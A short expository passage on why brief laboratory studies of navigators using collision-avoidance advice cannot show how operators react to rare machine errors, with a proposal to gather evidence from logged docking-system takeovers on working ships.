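Short experiments can't show how operators respond when machine errors are rare. This is one reason to go beyond brief laboratory tasks, as Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*. The 34 navigators in the collision-avoidance study saw 16 situations each, or 544 in all. If a real system gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 situations, an experiment of that size would contain about half an error on average. Experimenters therefore make machines fail far more often than a shipping company would tolerate, and participants who see frequent failures have good reason to stay alert.

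Working ships could supply some of the missing evidence. A docking system could log every approach, what it displayed and whether the navigator took over. Investigators could judge from the ship's position and speed which takeovers had been necessary. Comparing the first month with the twelfth would show whether navigators still catch the system's mistakes once they are used to it. Navigators would miss few errors, so several shipping companies would have to pool their records, including near misses they might prefer not to publish.
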